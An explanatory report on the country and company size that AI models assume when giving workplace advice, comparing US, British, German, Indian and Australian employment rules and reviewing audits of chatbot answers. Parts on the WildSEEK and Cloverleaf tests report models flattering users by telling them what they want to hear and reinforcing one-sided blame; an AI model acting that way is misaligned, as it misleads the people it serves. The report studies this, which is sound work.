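# Which institutional and legal culture language models assume when giving organisational advice

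## What does workplace advice take for granted?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with problems at work, such as a bullying manager, a dismissal that looks unfair, a complaint they need to word or an awkward announcement they have to make. Each assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce fitting replies. Good advice about work depends on where the person works. Employment law differs between countries and often between states, and the bodies that represent employees or hear their complaints vary just as much. A business of six people also lacks most of the departments that a business of 6,000 has. Users often mention none of this, so the assistant must ask, stay general or assume a setting. Many people suspect that it assumes a large American corporation.

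The question "My manager keeps taking credit for my work. What should I do?" is underspecified, because the right answer depends on facts the user has left out, such as the country. The stock reply is to document it, go to HR, and file a grievance if nothing changes. "Document it" recommends a paper trail, written records kept to prove later what happened, and so assumes that someone will one day weigh that proof under some set of rules. "Go to HR" assumes a human resources department that is separate from the manager. "File a grievance" assumes that the organisation has a formal process for receiving, investigating and deciding employees' complaints. The user also has to write records that are dated, factual, free of anger and fit for a stranger to read.

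Workplace advice assumes four things: a legal system, a body to complain to, a procedure and a style of writing. A model's institutional default is the legal system, workplace bodies and procedures it assumes when the user specifies none, and the style of writing comes with them. A model can get one of these assumptions right and another wrong. For example, it might state German dismissal law correctly but refer a shop assistant in a six-person bakery to the HR department, which a business that small is unlikely to have. Researchers have studied the assumed law far more than the assumed corporate routines, and have hardly studied the assumed size of the organisation. Evidence about one of these cannot be used as evidence about another.

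### What each layer contains

The legal layer depends on the jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or region whose law applies to the user's situation. Jurisdiction matters even in a dispute that no law regulates, because it determines what the employee risks by complaining. In the United States, employment is usually at-will, which means that either side may end it at any time without giving a reason, subject to exceptions. Most of the exceptions concern the employer's motive. An employer may not dismiss someone because of race or sex, or for reporting discrimination, but may dismiss someone for repeatedly complaining about who wrote a slide deck.

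By contrast, the *Kündigungsschutzgesetz* (1969, in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's text), Germany's dismissal protection act, requires an employer to justify dismissing an employee with more than six months' service. The reason must lie in the employee's person or conduct, or in urgent operational needs, and the employer has to prove the facts. Without such a reason, the dismissal is void. An at-will employee therefore keeps records to show a forbidden motive, since nothing else will help, while a German employee with this protection can wait for the employer to make its case and keeps records mainly to rebut it.

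An HR department is part of management, however sympathetic its staff may be. A trade union is independent of the employer and bargains for its members. A works council, as found in Germany and Austria, is an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, to be consulted or to decide jointly with the employer. IAB-Forum, the online magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, lists hearing grievances among a works council's duties, along with bargaining over transfers, dismissals and working hours. Labour inspectorates are state authorities that check whether employers meet the legal minimum on matters such as wages, hours and safety. For a worker with unpaid wages in a small workshop, the inspectorate is often the obvious place to go, and advice that considers only HR will leave it out.

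The procedural layer covers the order of steps and what each one triggers. A written complaint obliges the employer to hold a meeting in some places but creates no obligation in others. Style is the least visible layer. For example, a manager who asks for help with an announcement may get a reply recommending separate versions for staff, customers and investors. Planning communication this way, with a version tailored to each affected group, is called stakeholder messaging. It makes sense where those groups are large and hear the news through different channels, but the owner of a garage with five mechanics will probably tell everyone at once.

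### One dispute in four countries

Suppose the employee with the credit-taking manager works for an American company of 6,000. The complaint so far describes no breach of law. Federal law applies if the manager is acting on a forbidden ground, for instance by doing this only to the women on the team. The company almost certainly has an HR department and probably a written complaint procedure, which it adopted by choice. About one American employee in ten belongs to a union, and for those employees "grievance" usually has a more exact meaning: a claim, made under the collective agreement, that an outside arbitrator may eventually decide. The stock advice fits this employee fairly well. Most of it does not work in a firm of six, where the manager is probably the owner, nobody else can receive the complaint, and most federal discrimination law does not cover such a small employer.

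One part of the stock answer fits Great Britain better than the United States. Acas' *Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2015) sets the minimum that employers should follow. Acas is the public body that advises on and conciliates workplace disputes, and employment tribunals, the courts that hear these cases, must take its Code into account. Acas (2026) explains in a consultation on a new draft that, in some types of claim, tribunals can raise or cut an award by up to 25% if the employer or the employee unreasonably failed to follow the Code. An employee who attends a formal grievance meeting has a statutory right to bring a colleague or a trade union official. All of this applies regardless of the number of staff, so even a firm of six should hear a written grievance, though tribunals make allowance for an employer's size and resources.

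For a British employee with a problem at work, a "quiet word" is often enough, according to the foreword to the current Acas Code. The 2026 draft would bring informal resolution into the Code proper and would expect a worker who files a written grievance to say what informal steps were taken first. Acas's reason is that formal procedures cost UK employers an estimated £2.36 billion a year, while informal resolution costs a tenth as much. British employees can ordinarily claim unfair dismissal only after two years' service, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 shortens to six months from January 2027. An employee in the first months of a job is therefore closer to an American employee's position than the phrase "European employment protection" suggests.

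Germany offers routes that the stock answer omits. The *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the German Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, contains several that suit this dispute. Employees can ask to discuss how the employer assesses their performance, and can bring a member of the works council. They can inspect their personal file and add comments to it, which lets them record who did the work. They can also complain of unfair treatment by the employer or by colleagues, with a council member to assist or mediate, and must not be penalised for complaining. The works council must hear the grievance and, if it finds the grievance justified, press the employer to remedy it. If the council and the employer disagree, the council can take the matter to a conciliation committee, whose decision binds both sides unless the grievance concerns a legal entitlement. A dispute over credit seldom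 does, so the committee can arguably settle it.

German law provides for works councils in establishments with at least five permanent employees who can vote, three of whom must be eligible to stand. A council has one member in an establishment with six voting employees and 31 in one with 6,000. The statute's wording ("are elected") sounds mandatory, but as the Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* makes clear, the employees decide in practice whether to hold an election, and in small businesses they mostly do not. An answer that sends every German user to the works council would therefore be wrong in the same way as one that sends every American to HR, because the user's workplace may not have one.

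India's national rules on workplace grievances leave out many workers. The Industrial Relations Code, passed in 2020 and in force since November 2025, requires establishments with 20 or more workers to have a grievance redressal committee with equal numbers of employer and worker representatives. A worker who is dissatisfied with the outcome can go through a trade union to a government conciliation officer. The 6,000-person company must therefore have a body unlike either an HR department or a works council. But the Code's definition of "worker" excludes managers and better-paid supervisors, so the person whose boss used their slides may have no access to it. The firm of six needs no such committee. Its employees would take a sexual harassment complaint to a district-level committee, because only employers with ten or more employees must set up an internal one. The International Labour Organization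 estimates that close to nine in ten Indian workers are in informal employment, and many of them would first have to prove that an employment relationship exists.

### Where protection begins

Many employment rights apply only when an employer has a minimum number of employees. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, tells small businesses that equal-pay law applies to employers with at least one employee, most other discrimination law to those with at least 15, and the ban on age discrimination to those with at least 20. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Thresholds for Coverage Under Employment-Related Laws* adds the higher federal thresholds and Texas's own rules. The table compares these with the main thresholds in Germany, Australia and India.

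| Jurisdiction | Employees | What starts to apply |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | 1 | Equal pay for women and men |
| United States, federal | 15 | Bans on discrimination by race, sex, religion, national origin, disability and genetic information |
| United States, federal | 20 | Ban on age discrimination against people of 40 or over |
| United States, federal | 50 | Family and medical leave |
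| United States, federal | 100 | Advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs |
| Texas | 1 | State law on sexual harassment |
| Germany | 5 | Right to elect a works council |
| Germany | more than 10 | General protection from dismissal |
| Australia | 15 | Unfair-dismissal claims after 6 months' service instead of 12 |
| India | 20 | Grievance redressal committee |
| India | 300 | Government permission for layoffs in factories, mines and plantations |

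An employer's headcount rarely settles whether discrimination law applies. American state and local laws can cover employers that are too small for the federal thresholds, as the Texas rule on sexual harassment does, and the federal Civil Rights Act of 1866 bans race discrimination in contracts whatever the employer's size. So "your employer is too small for discrimination law" would be bad advice in Texas, though the federal thresholds seem to support it.

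The size of the workplace can also matter more than the size of the company. Family and medical leave requires an employer with at least 50 staff. According to the Texas Workforce Commission, the employee must also have worked there for twelve months, have worked 1,250 hours in the year before the leave, and work at a site with 50 colleagues within 75 miles. Someone at a remote depot of a 6,000-person company may therefore lack a right that colleagues at headquarters have.

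German law exempts firms with ten or fewer employees from dismissal protection, and it counts part-time staff as fractions. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit text, an employee who works up to 20 hours a week counts as 0.5, one who works up to 30 hours counts as 0.75, and trainees are left out. A firm with eight full-time staff and four people on 20 hours therefore has 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 10 employees and is exempt, although twelve people work there. If it hires one more person for 25 hours a week, the total rises to 10.75 and newer staff gain protection from dismissal after six months' service. The threshold was five employees before 2004, according to *Agenda 2010 Reform of German Labour Law*, and those already protected under the old rule could keep their protection, so two colleagues may have different rights depending on when they joined. The dismissal protection act's short deadline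 for going to court also applies to employees in the smallest firms.

Australia relaxes its unfair dismissal rules for small employers but does not exempt them. A business is small if it has fewer than 15 employees, including regular casual staff and the employees of associated companies. Its staff must serve a year before they can claim unfair dismissal, compared with six months elsewhere, and an employer who follows a short official code for small businesses has a defence against the claim. After a year, an Australian in a café of six is therefore protected from unfair dismissal, unlike most people in a German café of the same size. Whether a worker is protected depends on both the country's law and the size of the firm.

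Small workplaces are common. In OECD countries, firms with fewer than 250 employees provide roughly 60% of jobs. In a 2019 study of 99 countries, the International Labour Organization found that the self-employed and businesses with fewer than 50 people accounted for 70% of all employment, ranging from 58% in high-income countries to close to 100% in the poorest. It later estimated that about 58% of the world's workers are in informal employment, meaning work that labour law or social security does not cover in law or in practice. These figures describe workers in general, and people who use AI assistants are surely more urban, better educated and more likely to work at a desk. The share of users for whom advice suited to a large company fails could therefore be well below 70%, though it is unlikely to be small.

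### How the grievance procedure reached the American office

No American statute requires private employers to run a grievance procedure for non-union staff. Many do anyway, for historical reasons that sociologists have traced in some detail.

Before the 1960s, formal grievance procedures belonged mainly to unionised blue-collar industry. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whose Title VII banned employment discrimination, and in 1965 an executive order told government contractors to take "affirmative action". Neither measure spelled out what compliance required. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argued that these civil rights mandates threatened the legitimacy of arbitrary management, and that employers responded by extending grievance procedures to nonunion employees. Employers were most open to this pressure if they had many employees,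 a separate personnel department and close ties to the public sphere.

Edelman's data came from a convenience sample of 52 Californian employers, a weak basis for a national claim. In *The Legalization of the Workplace*, Sutton, Dobbin and colleagues (1994) revisited the question with nearly 300 employers across several industries and regional legal environments, following them from 1955 to 1985. They recorded when each employer adopted disciplinary hearings, grievance procedures for salaried staff and grievance procedures for hourly staff. They then used event-history analysis, which estimates how various conditions speed up or delay an event.

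Sutton and colleagues also tested other explanations. Business writers held that educated white-collar workers expected a say and would leave without one. Economists pointed to the cost of replacing people with skills specific to the firm. A more critical explanation was that managers wanted tighter control and hoped to keep unions out. Sutton and colleagues found strong support on all three outcomes for their own account, in which vague law and the personnel profession drove adoption. They also doubted that the 1964 act was the turning point, since workers at first had to sue on their own. Pressure on employers rose in the early 1970s, when the Supreme Court ruled that employees need not prove an intent to discriminate and Congress gave the EEOC the power to bring suits. When federal enforcement weakened after 1980, adoption slowed but did not reverse.

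The personnel profession matters most for the history of workplace advice. Personnel experts and labour lawyers told executives what the law required, and they had an interest in making it sound alarming. Sutton and colleagues describe them as "typically overstating the legal threat to employers" and recommending ways to comply that raised their own standing. One of these was the grievance procedure, which a writer they cite recommended in 1977 so that employees could settle complaints without turning to outside bodies such as the EEOC. The now standard advice to "go to HR" thus began partly as a way for employers to keep complaints inside the organisation.

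The courts then gave this standard advice legal force. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) describes a circular process, using equal-opportunity grievance procedures as its case study. The professions promote a procedure as the sensible response to unclear law, although there is little proof that it protects employers in court. Organisations adopt it, partly to cut costs and partly to display good faith. Judges come to see it as a mark of fair treatment, and it then does protect employers. The law is "endogenous" because the organisations it regulates help to make its content. In 1998, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against certain claims of harassment by a supervisor by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the complaint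 procedure.

That ruling gives American employees a sound reason to use the internal procedure, because those who don't can lose a later claim. The reason applies to harassment claims under American law, at employers that have a procedure and are large enough for Title VII to cover. In other cases the same advice may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification. Large employers and those with personnel departments adopted the procedure sooner, so a model that recommends it to everyone may be assuming a big company as much as an American one.

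### Written complaints elsewhere

Advice to "document everything" suits British and German workplaces as well as American ones, so it doesn't show that an answer assumes corporate America. Acas advises British employers to keep a written record of every disciplinary or grievance case, and the British formal procedure begins with a written grievance from the worker. German law lets employees add comments to their personnel file, which also creates a written record. Wherever courts or tribunals decide disputes on evidence, people who have dates and copies of emails will do better. The word "grievance" is also an unreliable sign of American assumptions, because a British user would recognise it as the ordinary term for a procedure that every employer should have, while a nonunion American in a small firm may have no such procedure.

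How things should be put in writing varies more than whether they need to be. In its 2026 draft, Acas moves away from words such as "allegations", "penalty" and "first offence", uses "concerns" at the informal stage, and suggests that a short, clear explanation will often be enough to open a formal grievance. Employers and worker representatives had told Acas that written grievances were becoming needlessly long and complex. An assistant that drafts four pages of numbered incidents under legal headings would add to that problem, even if it applied the right country's law.

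Details specific to the United States are better evidence of an American default. An answer might refer to at-will employment or the EEOC, treat a federal threshold as universal, or warn that HR exists to protect the company from lawsuits. Omissions also count, such as an answer to a German employee of a large manufacturer that never mentions the works council. Legal references are the clearest evidence because a statute or an agency belongs to one country, and models tend to cite American ones when a question is asked in English. A mention of an HR department indicates more about the assumed size of the employer than about its country, since employers in any country can have one.

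## Which country's rules do models apply when none is named?

When a question in English names no country, models pick American law more often than any other country's. Often, though, they describe several countries' rules or speak in general terms instead of picking one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, measured how often models commit to one country and which country they choose. The language of the question and an instruction to give only one answer both strongly affected the results.

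### Sixty prompts without a country

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Employment contract rules and termination protections". They removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terms, so only the language indicated a possible location. Ten of the prompts concern labour and social protection, including overtime, the minimum wage, family leave and the right to form a union. A bilingual researcher produced every prompt in English and Mandarin Chinese. A model that always defaulted to American law would apply it in both languages, while one that used language as a clue to location would apply a different country's law in each.

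They gave the prompts to four models from American companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). They tested each model under three conditions: with no system prompt (an instruction that a developer places before the user's message), with a system prompt to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, and with one that required a single best response. Sixty prompts in two languages, given to seven models under three conditions, produced 2,520 answers.

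A bilingual annotator labelled each answer by the country whose framework it mainly used, without seeing which model had produced it. An answer about US federal tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service counted as "American". An answer that covered both US and Chinese brackets counted as "multiple", and one that said only that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counted as "generic". Wang and Suresh used a human annotator because a language model might share the assumptions they wanted to detect.

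To check reliability, a second person independently labelled 150 of the answers and chose the same label for 125 (83.3%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. Kappa was 0.72 for the simpler question of whether an answer committed to one country at all. Labels this reliable can support a finding of a 30-point difference, but not one of two or three points.

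The table gives the results for the conditions with no system prompt and with a demand for one answer, as percentages of answers.

| Models from | System prompt | Language | US | China | Another country | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | None | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| US | None | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
| China | None | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
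| China | None | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| US | One answer only | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| US | One answer only | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| China | One answer only | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| China | One answer only | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no system prompt, the American companies' models answered 29.2% of English prompts with an American framework. This figure is a default rate, the share of answers that presuppose a given institution or procedure when the question gives no context. Nearly all of their other English answers compared countries or stayed generic, which is sensible when the question doesn't name a country. Instructing the models to be helpful barely changed the American share, which was then 30.0%.

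The results changed a great deal when the models had to give one answer. Across all seven models, 74.5% of the English answers then applied American law and 53.3% of the Chinese answers applied Chinese law. The instruction contained no information about the user's location, so it can only have brought out a preference the models already had. This preference does not simply follow the developer's nationality, because the Chinese companies' models applied American law to English prompts even more often than the American companies' models did.

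When a developer's instruction told the models to "give only one answer", about a fifth of the English answers from American companies' models settled on a single jurisdiction other than the US, a category that includes the UK, the EU and India. Many Chinese answers remained generic, because a model can obey that instruction with one general description. A user who writes "just tell me how much notice I have to give" may have a similar effect, though Wang and Suresh tested only the developer's instruction.

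### How much the language matters

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of language by subtraction. For American law, the language gap is

$$\Delta_{US} = p_{US}(\text{English}) - p_{US}(\text{Chinese}),$$

where $p_{US}$ is the share of answers that use an American framework. For the American companies' models with no system prompt, the table gives 29.2 − 0.8 = 28.4 percentage points, or 28.3 before rounding. The matching gap for Chinese law reverses the order of the languages: 42.9 − 0.4 = 42.5 points. To see how far the results depended on the particular models and prompts, Wang and Suresh repeatedly drew new samples of both and recalculated. This gave a 95% interval of 17.1 to 40.4 points for the American gap. Both gaps were positive for every one of the seven models under every system prompt.

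A large gap between the two languages means that the language of the question determines which country's law the user gets. It doesn't show a strong American default, because a model that gave American law in both languages would have a gap of zero. Language is a poor guide to which law applies to the user. A Chinese-speaking nurse in Toronto may receive Chinese labour law instead of Canadian, and an English-speaking engineer in Munich may receive American law instead of German.

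Models differed in how often they defaulted to American or Chinese rules. Across all three conditions, the American companies' models gave an American framework for 53.9% of English prompts (Gemini 3 Flash), 49.4% (Llama 3.1 8B), 43.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 25.0% (GPT-5.4). Even GPT-5.4, the lowest of the four, gave an American framework for 53% of English prompts when told to give one answer, compared with 15% with no system prompt and 7% when told to be helpful. These three figures are calculated from the range of results Wang and Suresh report with one model left out at a time. Among the Chinese companies' models, the share of Chinese prompts that received a Chinese framework ranged from 37.8% for Qwen3-8B to 68.3% for Qwen3.5-9B.

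### What the audit leaves open

Wang and Suresh offer several possible explanations for why language has this effect, but the design of their audit could not separate them. The text that models learn from may link English words for institutions with American agencies, or people who rated answers during training may have preferred American ones. Companies may also add hidden instructions to models accessed over the internet, and an English phrase and its Chinese translation may differ in more than language.

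The prompts also differ from real requests for help, since an employee rarely types "Employment contract rules and termination protections". A longer message might mention a city, a currency or a local body, and the assistant could ask a clarifying question. An assistant with access to earlier conversations might already have evidence of where the user lives, but it may not retrieve it. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on questions whose right answer depended on something the user had revealed in a conversation about another topic. For questions that depended on the user's age, location, religion or culture, a standard retrieval system placed a relevant conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. Such systems look for past conversations that resemble the current question, and a chat that shows the user lives in Britain may not resemble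 a question about dismissal.

Wang and Suresh do not publish results for workplace advice or any other single topic, but they do report the range of results with one topic left out at a time. If the 60 prompts form six topics of ten, as their numbering suggests, those ranges imply an American gap of at least 17.5 points in every topic, including labour, for the American companies' models with no system prompt. But all ten labour prompts are about law or public programmes, so they cannot show whether a model would send an employee to HR or assume an employer with thousands of staff.

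### Other languages

Chinese prompts almost never produced a purely American answer in this audit. A larger study, *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that American content still appears often in other languages, usually alongside local information. The study asked 32 models 44 questions that named no country, in 12 languages. The questions included how many days of paid vacation workers are entitled to, how many hours are in a working week and how long parental leave lasts.

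In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses. Because countries can share a rule, it would have appeared in 26% even if the models had favoured no country, so the excess was 24 percentage points. This excess was close to zero for Falcon 3 and reached 42 points for Grok 4.

Most of this excess came from responses that added American rules to the correct local ones. The model did this unprompted in 17.5% of responses, and gave the American answer instead of the local one in 6.5%. Wang and Suresh would label most responses of the first type "multiple", which explains much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. The difference matters to users because a Korean employee who sees both the Korean and the American leave rules can ignore the American ones.

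The results are too coarse to show whether employment questions are better or worse than average. The excess was 5 points for a group of three legal questions that included paid vacation, and 30 points for a much larger group that mixed working hours and parental leave with electric plugs and the shape of stop signs.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when countries share a language, the models favoured those with more speakers. In English they favoured the United States over Australia, New Zealand and South Africa, and in French they favoured France over Haiti and Mali. An Austrian employee who writes in German may therefore not get advice based on Austrian law.

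### What happens with real questions

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,077 real English queries from three public sets of chatbot conversations and one set that survey participants donated. Nearly all the queries concern sensitive subjects such as health, law, money or employment. The main comparison covers GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each with and without web search.

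One of their criteria, US bias, is close to the legal part of the institutional default. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, applied it to every answer, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge first checks the query for a sign of the country, such as the name of a US state or a mention of Medicare or the NHS. If there is none, it checks whether the answer presents American agencies, dollar amounts, licences or legal concepts as universal. The rubric's examples include at-will employment and the FMLA, the federal law on family and medical leave.

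An answer fails if it relies on American law without identifying it as American, even if the rest of the answer is general. For example, "Employment is usually at-will" would fail, but "In the United States, employment is usually at-will, so check your local rules" would pass. Advice to "go to HR" would also pass because it does not rely on American law.

Overall, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it, according to the paper's main results table. The running text does not match this table. It gives failure rates of 10.52% to 32.14% for the four worst criteria, including US bias, but 32.14% is not in the table and 9.13% is below that range. The text also says search reduced sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the table shows those failures rising from 9.01% to 19.11% with search.

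The appendix supports the table. It reports each model's US-bias failure rate separately for factual queries and for queries that need analysis or judgement. Weighting those rates by the number of queries of each type gives the following percentages.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13.7 | 9.3 |
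| Average | 9.1 | 13.2 |

The averages agree with the main table apart from rounding, so the table is the better guide.

The labels are less reliable than those in Wang and Suresh's audit. Two people who applied the US-bias criterion reached a kappa of only 0.279, and 0.396 after discussing their disagreements, by far the lowest of the criteria reported. In one example printed for this criterion, the question is about the easiest way to make money and the answer recommends Craigslist and DoorDash. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that assumes a country. The judge model was right on 83% of the 31 answers used to check it. With error rates like these, the 9.13% figure needs correcting for the judge's mistakes before anyone treats it as exact.

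### Why 9% and 75% can both be right

The two studies calculate their rates over different kinds of prompts. All of Wang and Suresh's prompts depend on jurisdiction, but many of the queries that Ceron and colleagues collected do not. An answer to "Foods high in protein", for example, is unlikely to get the law wrong. Of the 3,077 queries, 247 (8%) fall under judicial and legal information. Another 888 (29%) are economic and financial, but these range from tax and employment to trading strategies. Queries that name a country also lower the rate, because an answer about American law is correct when the user has asked about America.

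To estimate how much this could matter, suppose that failures happen only on queries that depend on jurisdiction but do not name one, and that these make up a share *s* of all queries. The failure rate among them is then the overall rate divided by *s*. Without search, that is 9.13% / 0.40 = 22.8% if *s* is 40%, and 36.5% if *s* is 25%. Ceron and colleagues do not report *s*, so these figures are illustrations, but they are close to the 15% to 30% that Wang and Suresh's models produced in English when they were not required to give a single answer. Ceron and colleagues did not test the condition that produced the 74.5% figure.

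The studies also classify answers differently. Wang and Suresh count "In the United States, unemployment insurance works as follows" as American, while Ceron and colleagues would pass it because it states its scope. Ceron and colleagues might fail a general answer that mentions one American agency in passing, while Wang and Suresh might count it as generic. Their rates could therefore differ even on identical answers.

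The misfit rate is the share of answers that rely on an institution or rule the described user does not have, and neither figure above measures it. Many people who write to an assistant in English are American, so an answer that applies American rules without naming the country may be correct for them. The same answer is wrong for a reader in Dublin or Mumbai, who gets no warning that the rules are American.

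### Why web search does not fix it

In the WildSEEK results, web search cut Gemini's failure rate by about a third but more than doubled the rates for Claude and GPT-5.4, even though it gives models access to current local sources. The paper tested only whether search reduced failures, and found a significant reduction for Gemini alone. These tests could not have detected an increase, so the "not significant" result for Claude doesn't mean that search made no difference to it.

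English searches may lead to foreign pages. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (Zha and Chang, 2026) examined the sources cited in Google's AI-written search summaries for health questions. When the questions were in English, only 2.7% of the cited sources for South Korea and 16.6% for Japan had a local web address. Asking the same questions in the local language raised these shares to 36.4% and 57.5%. Among English-speaking countries, local addresses made up 41.3% of citations for the UK but only 2.3% for India and 0.2% for Nigeria. An address ending in .com can belong to an Indian organisation, so these figures surely understate local sourcing. Even so, an Indian employee who asks about dismissal in English could easily receive an answer drawn from American pages.

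Asking in the local language from inside the country does not guarantee local sources either. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) varied the user's language and location separately in questions about current events in nine countries. For searches made from a country in its own language, 41.3% of the news outlets that ordinary search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the four language models tested. These findings on news and health may not apply to employment law, where official sites might rank higher, and a foreign source does not always lead to foreign advice. The two studies make American sourcing a plausible reason for the WildSEEK result but do not prove it.

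A software setting may also contribute. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer reported that turning on web search without giving a location added the sentence "The user is in an estimated location of United States" to GPT-5.5's hidden instructions, even when the model never ran a search. A reply said this was expected and advised developers to set the location themselves. The programmer found that declaring the location "approximate", with no country, removed the sentence.

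By contrast, OpenAI's web search guide for its Agents API states that if a developer leaves the location out, "No location is supplied to search." The guide may cover a different product from the one in the forum thread, and it describes what the search tool receives, whereas the programmer complained about what the model receives. If the sentence the programmer complained about was also present when Ceron and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it could account for part of that model's increase. It could not account for Claude's larger increase, because Claude is another company's system. Running the same queries with the search location blank, set to the United States, and set to Ireland would show how much of the American framing comes from the setting and how much from the pages the search finds.

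## Do models assume a large company with an HR department?

Models probably often assume a large company with an HR department, but no published study appears to have measured this. A researcher would have to ask for workplace advice without mentioning the employer's size, then count the answers that rely on an HR department, a grievance procedure or a communications plan. The closest studies either describe the company in the prompt or count something else. They offer the best evidence on keeping written records, which models clearly recommend, although nobody has published how often. The evidence is weaker for HR and grievance procedures. There is almost none for stakeholder messaging, although researchers have measured the formal, considerate tone that tends to accompany it.

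### Referrals to HR and other bodies

Counting referrals is not difficult, and researchers do it in other fields. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, used 1,845 answers for each of its cases. The share of answers that included advice to consult a professional ranged from 64.3% for mild stress to 95.5% for obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest count for lawyers in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*. They turned 65 American court cases about unlicensed legal advice into short conversations and ran them through 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. Of the 26,910 answers, 81.0% suggested a lawyer or legal aid organisation, and 61.5% firmly recommended one. The rate ranged from 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest to 96.0% for Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model. Newer models seemed to refer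 people less often, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Referrals also fell after the first reply in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points, so a test that stops after one reply would overstate how often models mention a lawyer in longer conversations.

None of these cases concerns employment law. The paper does include one workplace question as an illustration, from an employee who shouted "I resign" during an argument and walked out. GPT-5.5 Pro began its answer with "Assuming you're in California". This is only one answer, and Escher and colleagues, most of whom work at Berkeley, got it through a university's web interface that may have hinted at the location. The answer also assumes California law but nothing about the employer's size.

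The business school INSEAD summarises the closest study on HR in *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* (INSEAD Knowledge). The study asked eight models what to do about a colleague who showed signs of possible impairment in a responsible job, for example in aviation, healthcare, finance or construction. The models had to choose between handling it informally and escalating it through institutional channels. ChatGPT relied on company policy and treated a report to HR as routine. Mistral never recommended escalation in its standard mode, even when patients or air passengers might be in danger, but in its "thinking" mode it recommended immediate escalation in an aviation case. Possible physical harm made the models much more likely to recommend escalation, while an explicit duty to report made little difference.

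Mistral's answers are evidence that not every model sends everyone to HR. But INSEAD Knowledge publishes no rates, and the choice it describes depends on having formal channels, which a six-person building firm may not have.

No one appears to have published a count of how often models refer users to trade unions, works councils or labour inspectorates. Without one, even a good count of HR referrals would be hard to interpret. If 60% of answers mentioned HR and 50% also mentioned a union or a public authority, the models would be listing the user's options, whereas if only 1% mentioned anyone besides HR, they would be assuming a workplace with an HR department.

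The language of the question may also matter. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) asked six models in nine languages to rate how acceptable acts such as bribery, tax evasion and whistleblowing were. Ratings varied more between languages when the prompt implied an institutional problem without stating it than they did for private dilemmas such as deceiving a friend. In cases of what Powdthavee calls organisational betrayal, the models were more tolerant in Hindi and Bengali than in Danish and Japanese. The main planned comparison, between implied and explicit problems, was not statistically significant, and the study measured acceptability ratings rather than referrals to HR. The result is still a reason to count HR referrals in several languages, since models may recommend official channels less readily in some of them.

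### Paper trails

The most direct evidence on paper trails is *The Relational Risk Inside Your AI Rollout*, a test by Cloverleaf, a company that sells AI coaching for relationships at work. Cloverleaf wrote five workplace conflicts and ran each one three times on each of five leading models, for a total of 75 conversations. In each conversation, the employee sent a calm message, then a frustrated one, then one that blamed the other person for everything.

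Three trained reviewers scored only the reply to the third message. They rated it from 1 to 5 on each of five measures, for a maximum total of 25. The measures included whether the model questioned the user's own part in the conflict and whether it encouraged the user to repair the relationship.

Cloverleaf also split the replies into 638 pieces of advice, about 8.5 per reply. It describes much of this advice as self-protective, such as documenting the incident and building a case. One reply included the advice to "Keep your head down, document everything, and quietly build external options." Cloverleaf did not count record-keeping advice on its own, but grouped it under "tactical" with advice to make one's work more visible and to consider leaving. The test therefore shows that models advise angry employees to keep records, but not how often. Even a high rate would not be evidence that models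 assume an American employer, since records are useful elsewhere too.

Nor does the test show what size of company the models assumed, because several of the conflicts already implied a fairly large one.

| Conflict | The other person's position | Average score (of 25) | What the conflict implies about the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New manager of former peers | Below the user | 16.5 | Little |
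| New colleague after a reorganisation | Same level as the user | 13.8 | Several roles or teams to reorganise |
| Senior leader keeps rejecting ideas | Above the user's own manager | 13.0 | At least three levels of staff |
| Credit taken during a promotion cycle | Favoured by the boss | 10.5 | Regular promotion rounds |
| Boss seen as a micromanager | Directly above the user | 10.2 | Little |

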